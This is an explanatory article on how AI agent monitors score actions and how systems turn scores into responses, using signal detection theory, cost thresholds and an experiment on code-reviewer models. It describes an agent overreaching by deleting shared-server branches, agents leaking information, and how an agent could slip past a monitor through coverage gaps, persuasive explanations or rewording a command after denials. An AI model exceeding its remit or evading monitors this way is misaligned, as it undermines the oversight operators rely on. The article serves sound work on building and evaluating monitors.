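# Separating what an AI monitor detects from what the system does about it

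## What a monitor's score is and what happens to it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. An AI monitor is a second model or program that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and judges whether an action is harmful or unauthorised. An older safeguard was a prompt asking the user to approve each risky command. Users grew tired of these prompts and clicked "approve" without reading, or switched them off, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which both make coding agents, turned to monitors.

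A monitor's judgement of an action is usually a suspicion score, a number that is higher the more likely the action is to be harmful. The judgement doesn't stop anything by itself. Another part of the system has to turn it into a consequence, called the disposition, which can range from adding a line to a log to ending the agent's session.

A monitor's score is an estimate, and the disposition is what the system does with it. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. A reviewer model estimates a 20% chance that a patch (a proposed change to a program) will fail. The organisation then decides that letting a bad patch through is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. It should now reject patches that it would have accepted before, but the 20% estimate should stay the same because nobody has learned anything new about the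 patch. Engineers should therefore build the detector and the rule that acts on it as separate parts, change them one at a time, and report on them separately. Several deployed systems don't follow this advice, some of them for decent reasons.

### One deletion, start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, gives an example from an internal log of incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository, some on the programmer's own machine and some on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

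The monitor can evaluate that command only if the command reaches it. Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside the project run unchecked, but sends shell commands to the monitor unless the user has written a rule that lets them pass. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive command bypass the monitor, and it offers a setting that suspends such rules but adds some delay. The setting increases coverage, the share of an agent's activity that reaches the monitor.

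A monitor can score only a small share of an agent's actions. OpenAI's agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and under *Auto-review* a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which the reviewer saw 720 of 10,000 actions. A bad deletion among the other 9,280 would get no score, which is tolerable only to the extent that the sandbox limits the damage.

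Suppose the command does reach the monitor. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a wrong judgment. Here, the user's request is vague and the deletion is irreversible. Say the monitor gives the deletion 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is an estimate about this one deletion, and it is all that the monitor contributes.

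A rule then determines what the system does with the score. The simplest version is in the code of an early OpenAI reviewer, in a March 2026 change titled *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*. The reviewer model returns a risk score from 0 to 100, and a separate line of code approves the action if the score is below 80. Eighty is the threshold, the score at which the system's response changes; signal detection theory calls it the criterion. At a score of 85, the system denies the request to delete the branches. The agent receives the refusal and may continue by a safer route, perhaps by listing the branches and asking which to delete. If the threshold were 90, the system would allow the deletion even though the monitor's score was the same.

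Whether the decision was right becomes known last, if ever. The user may return and explain that they did want the server cleared, which would make the denial a mistake, or they may be relieved. Anthropic built its test set of real overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. Both require a person or a system to examine the action. If the deletion had run without being flagged and nobody had missed the branches, it would have stayed in the records as an ordinary command.

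### What a system can do with a score

The usual dispositions, from the one that interferes least with the agent to the one that interferes most, are these:

- Log the score and let the action run. A wrong flag costs a little storage, and the time of whoever reads the log later.
- Warn. When Claude Code's monitor flags the work of a subagent (a helper that the main agent has started), the system puts a security warning in front of the results and passes them on. A wrong flag makes the main agent treat sound work with needless suspicion.
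- Sample the action for audit. A person reads it after it has run, and a wrong flag costs some minutes of that person's attention.
- Hold the action until a person approves it. The reviewer loses the same minutes and the agent loses the waiting time, which may be a whole night if nobody is at the desk.
- Block the action and let the agent carry on. Anthropic puts the cost of a wrong block at a single retry. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues the reviewer denied 7 actions; after 4 of the denials the agent found a safer path, and after 3 it stopped to ask the user.
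- Pause the session. Claude Code stops and calls for a person after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, and Codex interrupts its current turn after 3 in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. If the flags were wrong, a long job stands still for nothing.
- Terminate. Where Claude Code runs without an interface for asking anyone, the same count of denials ends the process, and a mistake costs whatever the session had not yet finished.
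- Shut out the agent's identity. The software company MuleSoft offers one policy that detects rogue agents and another, a kill switch, that blocks them by identity. The operator configures the two separately and reviews a flagged agent's activity in between. A wrong flag that gets this far stops every task running under that identity.

The harm from a mistake does not rise steadily down this list. A block can do less harm than a hold that leaves the agent waiting for a person, even though a block is the stronger measure, if the agent can easily retry. The harm also depends on the action. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises its customers to sort agent actions by impact and reversibility into three groups: actions that run freely, actions that run but notify someone, and actions that wait for approval. Deleting branches from a shared server would require approval.

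One score can trigger several responses, each with its own threshold, so how much the monitor catches depends on the response. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents that may give in to recruitment and leak information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe catches most of the leaking ones. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, reviewers have to check that 5% of harmless calls as well as the leaking calls it catches. But an episode contains many calls, and 59% of episodes had at least one flag, so a system that halted the agent at every flag would halt more than half of all episodes. The figure would have been about 69% if flags were independent, but they cluster. Halting needs a stricter threshold, set at the episode level, and at that threshold the same probe catches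 only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak.

AI control is the study of how to use an AI that may be working against its users. Research in this field commonly pairs a suspicion score with a limited budget for human audits. For example, *Back to Basics* (2026) sets the score's threshold by the share of harmless runs that people have the capacity to check.

### Right flags, wrong flags and the base rate

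Take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor that flags every action above some threshold. The counts are invented.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 9 hits | 1 miss |
| Harmless (9,990) | 100 false alarms | 9,890 correct passes |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 9 in 10, or 90%. Some developers instead report the false negative rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses, here 1 in 10, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 100 in 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 9 in 109, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

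If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 9 of the 10 harmful actions in every 10,000, along with about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 100 of its 109 flags will therefore be wrong. For even half the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Whether 8% precision is bad depends on what the system does with each flag. If each flag makes the agent retry, stopping nine harmful actions takes a hundred retries, which is probably worthwhile. Ending the session at each flag would instead ruin a hundred sessions.

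The table doesn't show coverage because it includes only actions the monitor saw. But if this monitor sees only half of the harmful actions and catches 90% of those, the system as a whole catches 45%.

### Four ways of mixing detection and disposition

Some of the confusion between detection and response comes from how terms are defined. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, defines "real-time failure detection" as monitoring systems that track an agent, flag anomalies "and either halt execution or escalate to human oversight". Under that definition, a system that flagged every anomaly but neither halted the agent nor alerted a human would not count as failure detection.

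A monitor's design can also mix detection with response, most simply when the monitor returns only "block" or "allow". The threshold then sits somewhere inside the model, where nobody can read it or move it by a known amount. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier works this way. It returns a single yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking", which writes a policy about which errors to prefer into the detector. This is reasonable because a one-word answer is fast and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. The reviewer in OpenAI's documentation also returns a decision, with a rationale, whereas the code from March used a score with a threshold of 80. With only a decision, the operator can't distinguish a deletion that barely crossed the threshold from one that would have emptied the server. Both come back as "block", so the operator can't log the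 first and terminate on the second. Anthropic's customers can also write their own block and allow rules in ordinary prose, which the classifier reads along with its other rules. An administrator who adds an exception for one team therefore changes the detector as well as the policy, and would have to rerun the tests to find out what else changed.

A monitor's probability estimate can mix detection with the decision about how to respond if its instructions say how bad each kind of error is and give the threshold before it judges. Kudum and colleagues tested this on four reviewer models, using 400 patches whose test results they already had. They asked for the probability of failure under two prompts that differed only in the lines stating how bad each error was and the resulting threshold. One prompt treated both kinds of error as equally bad, while the other treated accepting a bad patch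 as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. The reported probabilities differed between the prompts by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

Much of that movement is noise, because the models also gave different numbers when an identical prompt was repeated. After subtracting this variation, the shift was small, at 2.0 to 6.8 points, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was indistinguishable from zero. In one condition, Mistral-medium-3.5 gave the threshold printed in the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, and it never gave that number in the matched cases where the prompt did not contain it. Three of the four models reported *lower* risk on average under the prompt that heavily penalized bad acceptances, and the fourth hardly moved, so the models were not simply becoming more cautious. Because the shift is not a steady bias, it is hard to see how an operator could correct for it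 without measuring it again for every model and every set of penalties.

A change in threshold can be mistaken for a change in the monitor's ability to detect harm. Suppose the team behind the table lowers its threshold after an incident, and the monitor now flags all 10 harmful actions, along with 600 harmless ones. The team could correctly report that recall has risen from 90% to 100%, and a user could correctly complain of six times as many false alarms. But the detector still gives every action the same score as before. Telling a better detector from a lower threshold requires a measure that uses both error rates, such as the d′ and ROC curves of signal detection theory. OpenAI described a similar choice for the code reviewer it had trained, saying it had accepted "modestly reduced recall" because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

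Finally, a count of blocks can be mistaken for a count of detections, because a system can block an action without detecting anything. In Claude Code, an organisation's deny rules stop a command before the classifier sees it, and the system also denies a call when the classifier returns no usable verdict. Anthropic leaves denials without a verdict out of the list of recent denials shown to the user, which keeps them separate from detections. The early OpenAI code in *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)* instead recorded a risk score of 100 and denied the action if a review failed or ran longer than 90 seconds. Denying the action is defensible, but the score did not come from an assessment of it. To anyone who tallied the scores without reading the accompanying rationales, server trouble would have looked like a surge in extremely dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's documentation for the released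 product treats timeouts separately from denials, and the system tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

The number of blocks is misleading in other ways too. An agent that tries the same deletion three times in slightly different words produces three blocks but only one incident, and a detection that leads only to a log entry produces no block. Wrong blocks also count as much as right ones, so the 7 denials in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues could have stopped seven dangerous commands or seven harmless ones. They measure recall on synthetic dangerous cases, where they knew beforehand what the reviewer should deny, and do not present the 7 denials as a measure of detection.

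## Theory: discrimination, thresholds and the cost of errors

Signal detection theory provides the mathematics for distinguishing a better detector from one with a lower threshold. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and it later spread to psychology and medical diagnosis. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes discriminability, which is how well the evidence separates two states of the world, from response bias, which is how cautiously the decision maker sets the criterion. In an AI monitoring system, discriminability is a property of the detector, while response bias comes from the rule that determines how the system responds to each score.

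### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The counts are again invented, but this time they follow from an assumption about the scores, so we can calculate the effect of moving the threshold. The scores of the harmless actions form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the harmful actions form a second bell curve of the same width, centred on 3. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), which is 3 for this monitor.

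The curves overlap because some harmless actions look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) shows the same overlap for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In its illustration, normal eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Moving the threshold within that range trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse.

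Three thresholds on the monitor's score give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged (of 100) | Harmless actions flagged (of 99,900) | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 84 | 2,273 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 135 | 27% |

At a threshold of 2, the monitor flags every harmless action that scores more than two standard deviations above the harmless average. On a bell curve, that is about 2.3% of harmless actions, or 2,273. The same threshold is one standard deviation below the harmful average, so the monitor flags 84% of harmful actions.

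This monitor is good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. It would score a randomly chosen harmful action higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time. But at a threshold of 2, only one flag in 28 is correct, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a threshold here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of actions, compared with about 97.7% for this monitor at a threshold of 2 and about 99.8% at a threshold of 3.

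### Measuring the detector without the threshold

Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and t for the threshold. The rates in the table are then

recall = Φ(d′ − t)

false positive rate = Φ(−t)

The function z runs Φ backwards: it takes a share and returns a number of standard deviations, so that z(84%) is 1 and z(50%) is 0. Applying it to both lines gives z(recall) = d′ − t and z(false positive rate) = −t. Subtract one from the other and the threshold cancels:

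d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

In the example, a threshold of 2 gives 1 − (−2) = 3, and a threshold of 1 gives 2 − (−1) = 3. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for this measure and related ones.

The team that lowered its threshold after an incident started with a monitor that had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which makes d′ about 3.6. After the change, the monitor flagged all 10 harmful actions and 600 of the 9,990 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 6%. The formula can't be used to calculate d′ from a recall of 100%, because z(100%) is infinite, a common problem when harmful examples are few. But it can be used to calculate the expected recall from d′ and the false positive rate. A detector with a d′ of 3.6 and a false positive rate of 6% should have a recall of about 98%, so flagging all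 10 harmful actions is roughly what the old detector would have done at the lower threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. A very strict threshold is at the lower left, where the monitor flags almost nothing, and a very lenient one is at the upper right, where it flags almost everything. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve but does not change the curve. A better detector has a higher curve. Swets and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. This area equals the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so the monitor in the example has an area of 0.98.

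Swets and colleagues also describe a 1988 study in which discrimination itself improved. Six general radiologists read mammograms unaided, and months later read them again with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. They could keep their false positive rate at 20% and raise recall from 67% to 80%, or keep their old recall and cut the false positive rate from 20% to 8%. In a hospital seeing 1,000 cases, about a third of them cancers, that would mean either 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold alone would find more cancers but also produce more false alarms.

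The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, but often they don't. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collected ROC curves from experiments on vision, memory and animal learning, and from practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. If the widths were equal, plotting z(recall) against z(false positive rate) would give a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets found straight lines, but their slopes were mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. The slope is the spread of scores for "noise" (here, harmless actions) divided by the spread for "signal" (here, harmful ones).

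Harmful actions may well vary more than harmless ones, since they include everything from a crude deletion to a slow leak. Suppose their scores still average 3 but have a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a slope of 0.67. The monitor now catches 91, 75 and 50 of the 100 harmful actions at thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, and the formula gives a d′ of 2.3, 2.7 and 3.0. A team that raised its threshold would therefore report a higher d′ even though its detector had not changed. Measuring several points on the curve avoids this problem, as does using the area under it, which allows for different slopes. Unequal widths also make an extremely low score evidence of harm, because the wider distribution is higher at both ends. Swets mentions this in a footnote, and considers the resulting distortions small and confined to the edges of the graph.

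### What each error costs

The ROC curve shows which combinations of recall and false-alarm rate a monitor can achieve. Choosing one requires deciding how bad a missed detection is compared with a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given its score. Let C(false alarm) be how much worse it is to flag a harmless action than to let it pass, and C(miss) how much worse it is to pass a harmful action than to flag it. Flagging the action has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice once

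p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and shows that the threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the system should act when the probability of harm reaches about 0.1%. The threshold rises to about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad, and to about 9% if it is 10 times as bad. It is therefore often right to block an action that is probably harmless.

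The monitor's score has to become a probability before the rule can use it. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 999. The score multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, the height of the harmful curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless one. For two bell curves of equal width the ratio is e^(d′x − d′²/2), where x is the score, and in the example this is e^(3x − 4.5). A score of 2 therefore means a 0.45% probability of harm and a score of 3 means 8.3%. Setting the probability equal to each cutoff and solving for x gives the best thresholds:

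| How many false alarms a miss is worth | Act when the probability reaches | Best threshold | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 93 | about 6,680 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.27 | 77 | about 1,170 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.03 | 49 | about 120 |

A badly placed threshold can make a good monitor worse than none. Suppose one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Letting everything through results in 100 misses, equivalent to 10,000 false alarms. The best threshold reduces that total to about 3,490, but a threshold of 1 raises it to about 16,080.

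The rule works fairly well even when the team can only roughly estimate the cost of a miss, at least in the example. If a miss is really as costly as 100 false alarms and the team guesses 50 or 200, its errors cost 6 to 8% more than they would have with the correct ratio. A guess of 10 raises the cost by half, and a guess of 1,000 more than doubles it. A rough estimate is therefore worth having, but whether the ratio is 100 or 150 matters little.

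Swets and colleagues give the same rule in a form that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the odds against harm multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. They add that slopes in practice run from about 5 for a strict threshold to 1/5 for a lenient one. In the example, the best slopes are about 1, 10 and 100 because harmful actions are rare. The two stricter points lie near the left edge of the graph, where the false positive rate is below 1.2%. The area under the curve averages over the whole graph, including large regions that no operator would use, so two monitors with the same area can perform very differently at the low false positive rates that matter here.

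The harm from an error can change while the detector stays the same. Swets and colleagues mention that a less invasive needle biopsy had made false alarms in mammography less harmful, so radiologists may have moved to a more lenient threshold. An AI company that makes a wrong block less disruptive, say by letting the agent retry at once, has the same reason to lower its threshold, even if its monitor has not improved.

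Costs also differ from one item to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $2,000 payment when it reaches about 3%. The fraud detector can estimate that probability without using these costs. Similarly, the same monitor can score all of an AI agent's actions, while the system sets a lower threshold for intervening when the agent tries to delete a production database than when it tries to delete a temporary file.

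### Three responses to one score

A system can use the thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 together. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision maker with a set of graded actions can set two or three thresholds on the same probability scale. For example, the system could log every action that scores at least 1, send those that score at least 2 to a person who reads them afterwards, and block those that score at least 3.

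| Score | Response | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 2 | 84,050 | 0.003% |
| 1 to 2 | Log | 14 | 13,577 | 0.1% |
| 2 to 3 | Review | 34 | 2,138 | 1.6% |
| 3 and above | Block | 50 | 135 | 27% |

This system detects 98% of harmful actions but stops 50% of them. In the log band, one action in 1,000 is harmful, which is exactly the base rate, so a person reading log entries at random would find harm no more often than by reading random actions from all traffic. The entries can still help to reconstruct an incident, but reading them at random is a poor way to find one.

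Each boundary has its own cost ratio, which depends only on the two neighbouring responses. Blocking replaces review at a score of 3 if stopping a harmful action, rather than reviewing it later, is worth about 11 times the extra harm done by a wrong block. Review replaces logging at 2 if having a person see a harmful action is worth about 223 needless reviews. Logging begins at 1 if a record of a harmful action is worth some 4,500 useless log entries, which is not a lot because each entry takes very few resources.

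Some responses have no band of scores in which they are the best choice. Elkan shows that a decision is never worth taking if another costs no more whatever the truth is. If holding an action overnight for approval costs more than blocking it with an easy retry, and protects no better, no score justifies a hold. The operator can remove that response from the system without examining the detector.

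### When review hours set the threshold

Many teams start from the number of reviewers they have and never put a price on errors. At five minutes each, the 2,172 reviews in the table would take 181 hours. A team with 40 hours can do 480. If the system still blocks at 3, the lower edge of the review band has to rise from 2 to about 2.51. Reviewers then see 19 harmful actions instead of 34, and the other 15 drop into the log. (This supposes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it, which is generous, since a person reading flags is a second detector with errors of their own.)

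This resembles the goal of getting the highest recall for a fixed false positive rate, which Swets and colleagues list beside the cost rule. A practical advantage is that the team needs only a ranking, not probabilities, because reviewers can take the 480 highest scores below the blocking threshold.

But a review budget implies a tradeoff between catching harmful actions and doing needless reviews, even if nobody chose it. A review threshold of 2.51 is right if getting one harmful action reviewed justifies about 48 needless reviews. If the organisation thinks it justifies 223, it has hired too few reviewers. Extra hours have diminishing returns. Reviewers find 19 harmful actions in the first 40 hours and would find about 7 more in another 40. If the agents' traffic doubled and the review hours did not, the threshold would rise to about 2.68 and recall in review would fall, even though the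 detector and how much each kind of error matters had not changed.

### Rescaled scores and yes-or-no verdicts

If a team multiplies every score by ten and moves the threshold from 2 to 20, the monitor flags the same actions as before. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, including converting them to probabilities, leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because every threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one with the same recall and false positive rate. Swets concludes from this that scores that look nothing like a bell curve can still have an ROC curve that fits the bell-curve model, so the model describes only the ROC curve, not the raw scores. A team should therefore calculate d′ from error rates, because averages and standard deviations taken directly from scores on a 0 to 100 scale can give a misleading answer.

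Rescaling the scores does change the system's behaviour if the threshold isn't adjusted to match. The early OpenAI reviewer approved actions with a risk score below 80. If a new version ranked every action in the same order but gave scores ten points higher, the same threshold would deny more actions. An ROC curve wouldn't reveal the problem, because it contains no information about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The cost rule depends on calibration, but a detector that ranks well and exaggerates its probabilities is still usable. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that tends to put items in the right order but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. Elkan advises finding the threshold for such a detector by experiment.

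Reducing the score to "block" or "allow" loses information. Suppose the monitor applies a threshold of 2 internally and gives the operator only the verdict. The operator now wants to end the session of any agent the monitor flags, and can tolerate about 135 false alarms. With the scores, the operator could raise the threshold to 3 and catch 50 harmful actions. Without them, the operator can't tell the 2,357 flags apart, and would have to ignore most of them at random to get down to 135 false alarms, catching only 5 harmful actions.

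In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell defines one source of evidence as more informative than another if someone using it can match every result the other makes possible, whatever actions are available and whatever the losses. For questions with two possible answers, such as harmful or harmless, he proves that one source is more informative in this sense if and only if someone could imitate the other by adding randomness to it.

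QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example of how a more informative signal can be used to imitate a less informative one. Applied to a monitor, harmful actions are rated high, medium or low 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and harmless actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Tossing a coin to turn each medium rating into high or low leaves a two-way verdict that flags 75% of harmful actions and 25% of harmless ones. An operator with all three ratings can reproduce that verdict with a coin, but can also flag only the high ratings, for 60% recall and 10% false positives, or both the high and medium ratings, for 90% and 40%. An operator with only the two-way verdict can't achieve either result. Ignoring half of the flags at random, for instance, gives 37.5% recall and 12.5% false positives, which is worse on both counts than flagging only the high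 ratings.

Blackwell's comparison can't rank every pair of monitors. One such pair is the monitor from the main example and the one whose harmful scores are more widely spread. At a threshold of 2, both raise 2,273 false alarms, and the first catches 84 harmful actions to the second's 75. At a threshold of 4, both raise about 3 false alarms, but the first catches 16 and the second 25, so their ROC curves cross. The first monitor is better for sending actions to review, and the second is better for terminating sessions, even though it has the smaller area under its curve (0.95 against 0.98). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) says of medical classification that where neither source dominates, no ranking holds in every context, and the value of a system depends on the threshold for intervening.

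If one monitor's curve lies above another's at every point, a team can adopt it before anyone has decided what the system will do with the scores. Blackwell showed in 1953 that, with two states of the world, comparing monitors on every choice between two actions is enough to establish his ranking (restated in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, 2021), and each such choice corresponds to a threshold. If the curves cross, the team that builds the detector needs to know roughly which dispositions it is for. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) proposes a way to measure differences in informativeness between calibrated predictors, across all decisions whose stakes stay within a fixed bound.

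### The weather forecaster's version

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI monitoring, and their cost-loss model goes back to Ångström in 1922. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the model for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A user can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if it comes. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so the user should protect when p exceeds C/L.

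This is the earlier rule with the costs counted differently. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes, so a false alarm costs C, and a miss costs L − C more than protecting would have. Substituting these values into the earlier formula gives C/L. This way of counting fits any response that costs the same for right and wrong flags, such as a review that takes five minutes either way.

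C/L differs from one user to another. Richardson quotes estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of frost, the orchard owner should protect the trees and the road authority should not grit the roads. Neither has any reason to ask the forecaster for a different probability.

A forecaster who says only "frost" or "no frost" has to pick one threshold for everyone. Richardson shows the effect with ECMWF forecasts of rain five days ahead. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a C/L of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast. Users with a C/L above 0.6 or below 0.2 gained nothing over knowing only how often it rains. Probabilities from an ensemble (many runs of the model with slightly different starting conditions) helped a much wider range of users, provided that each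 acted at their own threshold. Some of that gain comes from the extra runs, which contain information that a single run lacks. But some comes from letting users act at their own thresholds, because when Richardson applied one threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 to all users of the ensemble, each served only a limited group.

Summary scores can mislead for weather forecasts, as they do for monitors. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, one standard measure of skill gave 0.06 and another gave 0.65. The low figure is the average benefit over users with every possible cost-loss ratio, most of whom gain nothing from forecasts of such a rare event. The high figure is close to the benefit for the user who gains most. Harmful agent actions are rarer than heavy rain, so a single skill score for a monitor is likely to be at least as misleading. ECMWF still plots the value of its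 forecasts against users' cost-loss ratios. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* includes winter 2021–22 as an example.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's shepherd boy. They price the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10) and the loss at $600 (three sheep), so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, and he would still be doing his job. They conclude that a forecaster who gives a plain yes or no implicitly assumes what errors cost the users, and that giving probabilities separates forecasting from decision making.

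### Where real systems depart from the model

Everything so far assumes that the scores stay the same when the policy changes. This is true of a thermometer, whose reading doesn't depend on what the doctor plans to do about a fever. It may not be true of a language model whose prompt includes the policy, as Kudum and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties indicated. If the scores do change, changing the threshold also changes the ROC curve, and the team has to measure the detector again.

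The arithmetic also holds only if the mix of actions is stable, though a change in the base rate alone is manageable. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new base rate, and in terms of odds the correction is a single multiplication. Suppose developers calibrate a monitor on a test set in which half of the actions are harmful, and it gives some action a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who used the 90% without correcting it would overestimate the risk by a factor of 100. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold also falls from 2.27 to 1.50 when harmful actions become ten times as common.

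Elkan's correction holds only if the harmful actions remain the same sort as before, and so do the harmless ones. That is a strong assumption for agents that get new tools and new tasks every few weeks. If the agents in the example took on more server administration, and the average score of harmless actions rose from 0 to 0.5, false alarms at a threshold of 2 would rise from 2,273 to about 6,670. The curve would also drop, with d′ falling to 2.5, and changing the threshold could not restore it.

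People and agents, unlike the weather, also respond to what the system does. Roulston and Smith model users who tire of false alarms, so that fewer of them respond as the warning threshold falls. For a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and moderately impatient users, the best threshold rises from 1% to about 30%, and using it cuts the expected cost by more than half in the most favourable case. They chose the form of the impatience for convenience and say that the real relationship between false alarms and response is poorly understood, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

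An agent can react more directly by trying again. At a threshold of 2, the monitor flags 84% of harmful actions. If an agent reworded a harmful command after each denial, and each version were scored independently, it would have a 40% chance of getting one past the monitor within three attempts. The true figure is lower, because scores for near-identical commands are surely not fully independent, but recall measured on single actions can't show how much lower. Blocking also affects the numbers that go into the cost rule, since a blocked action often leaves no record of whether it would have done harm.

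## Controlled experiments on AI monitors

Researchers can test whether a monitor's scores depend on the policy for acting on them by showing a model the same evidence twice and changing only the prompt's information about the consequences of its judgement. Kudum and colleagues ran this test on four models that review code. They also measured how much harm the altered scores caused and whether a different design avoids the problem.

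### The same patch under two sets of costs

The experiment used 360 issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features, from public Python projects. Each issue came with two patches by the same AI coding agent, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, for a total of 720 patches. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5, which ran inside Codex. Each reviewer read the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, without using tools. The four reviewers produced 15,792 responses across all versions of the experiment.

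The main comparison used 400 of the patches. The equal-cost prompt set the threshold for rejection at 50%, and the 10:1 prompt set it at 1/11, or about 9.1%. Both prompts contained the same second model's one-word verdict on the patch, WARNING or CLEAR.

The reported probability changed least for Grok, by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and most for Mistral, by 16.9. DeepSeek gave the same probability under both prompts for 31% of patches, and the other three models did so for about 10%.

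To find out how much of this was noise, Kudum and colleagues repeated some prompts verbatim, but only for 40 cases per reviewer. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Reviewer | Costs changed | Nothing changed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
| Grok-4.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
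| GPT-5.5 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

Only DeepSeek's interval includes zero. GPT-5.5's estimate changed by more than 10 points on average between identical calls, about twice as much as the costs raised it.

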